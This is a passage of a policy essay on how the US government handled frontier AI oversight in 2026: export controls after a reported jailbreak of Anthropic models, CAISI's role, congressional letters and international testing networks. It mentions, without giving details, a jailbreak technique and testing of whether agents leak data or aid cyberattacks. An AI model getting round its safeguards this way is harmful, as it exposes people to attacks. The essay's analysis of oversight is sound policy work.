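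Officials may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those with access to Mythos after officials approved an earlier version, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Amazon's call may only have tipped a decision that was already close. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but it isn't clear whether they had run their own tests or had only heard about Amazon's. If they had only heard about Amazon's, their calls added little evidence.

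Combining evidence should have helped here. The most useful missing fact was whether Fable could do anything that models already on sale couldn't, and an official could have found out by running Amazon's prompts on some of those models. CAISI was the obvious office to ask. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. The case matters for proposals to let experts pass raw warnings straight to the top, because Jassy's warning got through undiluted but without any comparison to show how serious it was.

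### Why the controls came off

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The public learned CAISI's judgement of the disputed model from its developer, Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

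Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer gives a more political explanation, in which Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

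These explanations are compatible, and the published evidence doesn't show which mattered most. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the controls were a response to something close to a false alarm. Even so, the government gained a narrower safeguard and better access to future models. Developers also learned that a voluntary system could quickly become compulsory. Ten days after Trump signed an order ruling out formal licensing, an unnamed person told Axios that the system was a "de-facto licensing regime".

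### Letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supports the NSA's role but asks the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main reason was that outside researchers and businesses could use CAISI's findings, such as the serious security flaws it had reported in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to avoid unsafe products.

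Five Democratic senators wrote on 4 August to ask how the administration decides that a model threatens national security, and what part CAISI and each of the other agencies plays. They also asked how a company could challenge a decision and whether outside experts could take part in testing. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists their nine questions. Warner, one of the five, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and can read classified reports. Since even he had to ask what the standards were, the problem probably went beyond secrecy from the public.

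Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, followed with a letter on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's AI plan it was supposed to publish them where appropriate. Fall had resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST was also running CAISI. Khanna cited press reports and asked why the White House had removed both directors, but elsewhere in the letter he says that Fall resigned, which the AP also reports.

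### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

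The Force's stated tasks are to keep America ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious groups and others, so it is not really a body for combining evidence. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, says it concentrates on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Trump has asked for a report on AI's risks, but according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News, he commissioned it from a separate group, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

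The Force could still improve the supply of evidence. At a meeting on 12 November, its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and how banks, power companies and similar businesses could disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that a 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. Many of the delays in 2026 happened because companies knew about an incident and did not report it, so a reporting standard might help more than another assessment.

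CAISI became CAISSI that autumn. On 8 November the AP reported that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked not to be named because they feared repercussions for current staff. According to ABC News, the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. ABC News does not identify the White House office, so it may not have been the Force.

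Cairncross lost his job later in November and Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is meant to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January and could hold hearings on their unanswered questions.

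### Secrecy and closeness to the president

There is a reasonable case for what the administration has done. A full report on how a model breaks into a bank, or on which prompts defeat its safeguards, could help attackers. Companies may tell the government more if they know that competitors won't read it. A direct line to the White House also lets warnings bypass NIST and the Commerce Department, which CAISI's findings would normally pass through first. The June decision suggests that a phone call from a chief executive has more influence than findings sent by that route. Some people told the AP that a closer connection could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

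Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry or the president. CAISI's staff have good reason to be careful, because no statute protects them, they have no permanent director, and they saw one director removed after four days. The National Intelligence Council lost its two top officials in 2025 after contradicting the administration. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding about AI. But an outsider would need the original finding to detect a change, and an informal reporting line may leave no record that the president received the warning.

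An institute can be close to power and still publish its findings. Jade Leung, the British institute's technology chief, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Despite these ties to the head of government and the intelligence services, the institute published its results on Mythos within days. It reported how far the model had got, but not how to repeat the attack. Its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3 did much the same for that model's safeguards.

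The need to protect sensitive details justifies withholding parts of a report, but it is a weak argument for withholding the whole report. It is an even weaker argument for keeping results from Congress, whose intelligence committees regularly handle classified information. The argument for letting experts report directly to the president is better, provided they can also send the same finding to someone he can't fire.

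Two bills would change parts of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would establish CAISI in law and authorise up to $20 million a year for it. That would make the center harder to abolish, although the National Intelligence Council's basis in law did not protect its senior staff. On 10 November, two House members introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would solve the access problem but leave the judgement with the same agency.

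### Joint tests by the international network

If a government stops its institute from publishing a warning, an institute in another country can still publish one. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have run joint tests of the same models to see whether they get the same results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a small trial first. Later exercises tested how well safeguards work in languages other than English, and whether AI agents leak private data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

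The network has learned mostly about how to test models. Results can change with the number of attempts a model gets or the way a tester translates a question, so a difference between two countries' findings may have little to do with the model. Governments need this work on testing methods before they can combine their evidence. The network has not issued anything like a National Intelligence Estimate, and in December 2025 it took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

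The parallel channels are also less independent than they seem. Most of the leading models are American, and Britain's institute tests them with the developers' permission. The controls of June 2026 applied to every foreign national, with no stated exception for allied governments, so the British institute's testers would have needed a licence.
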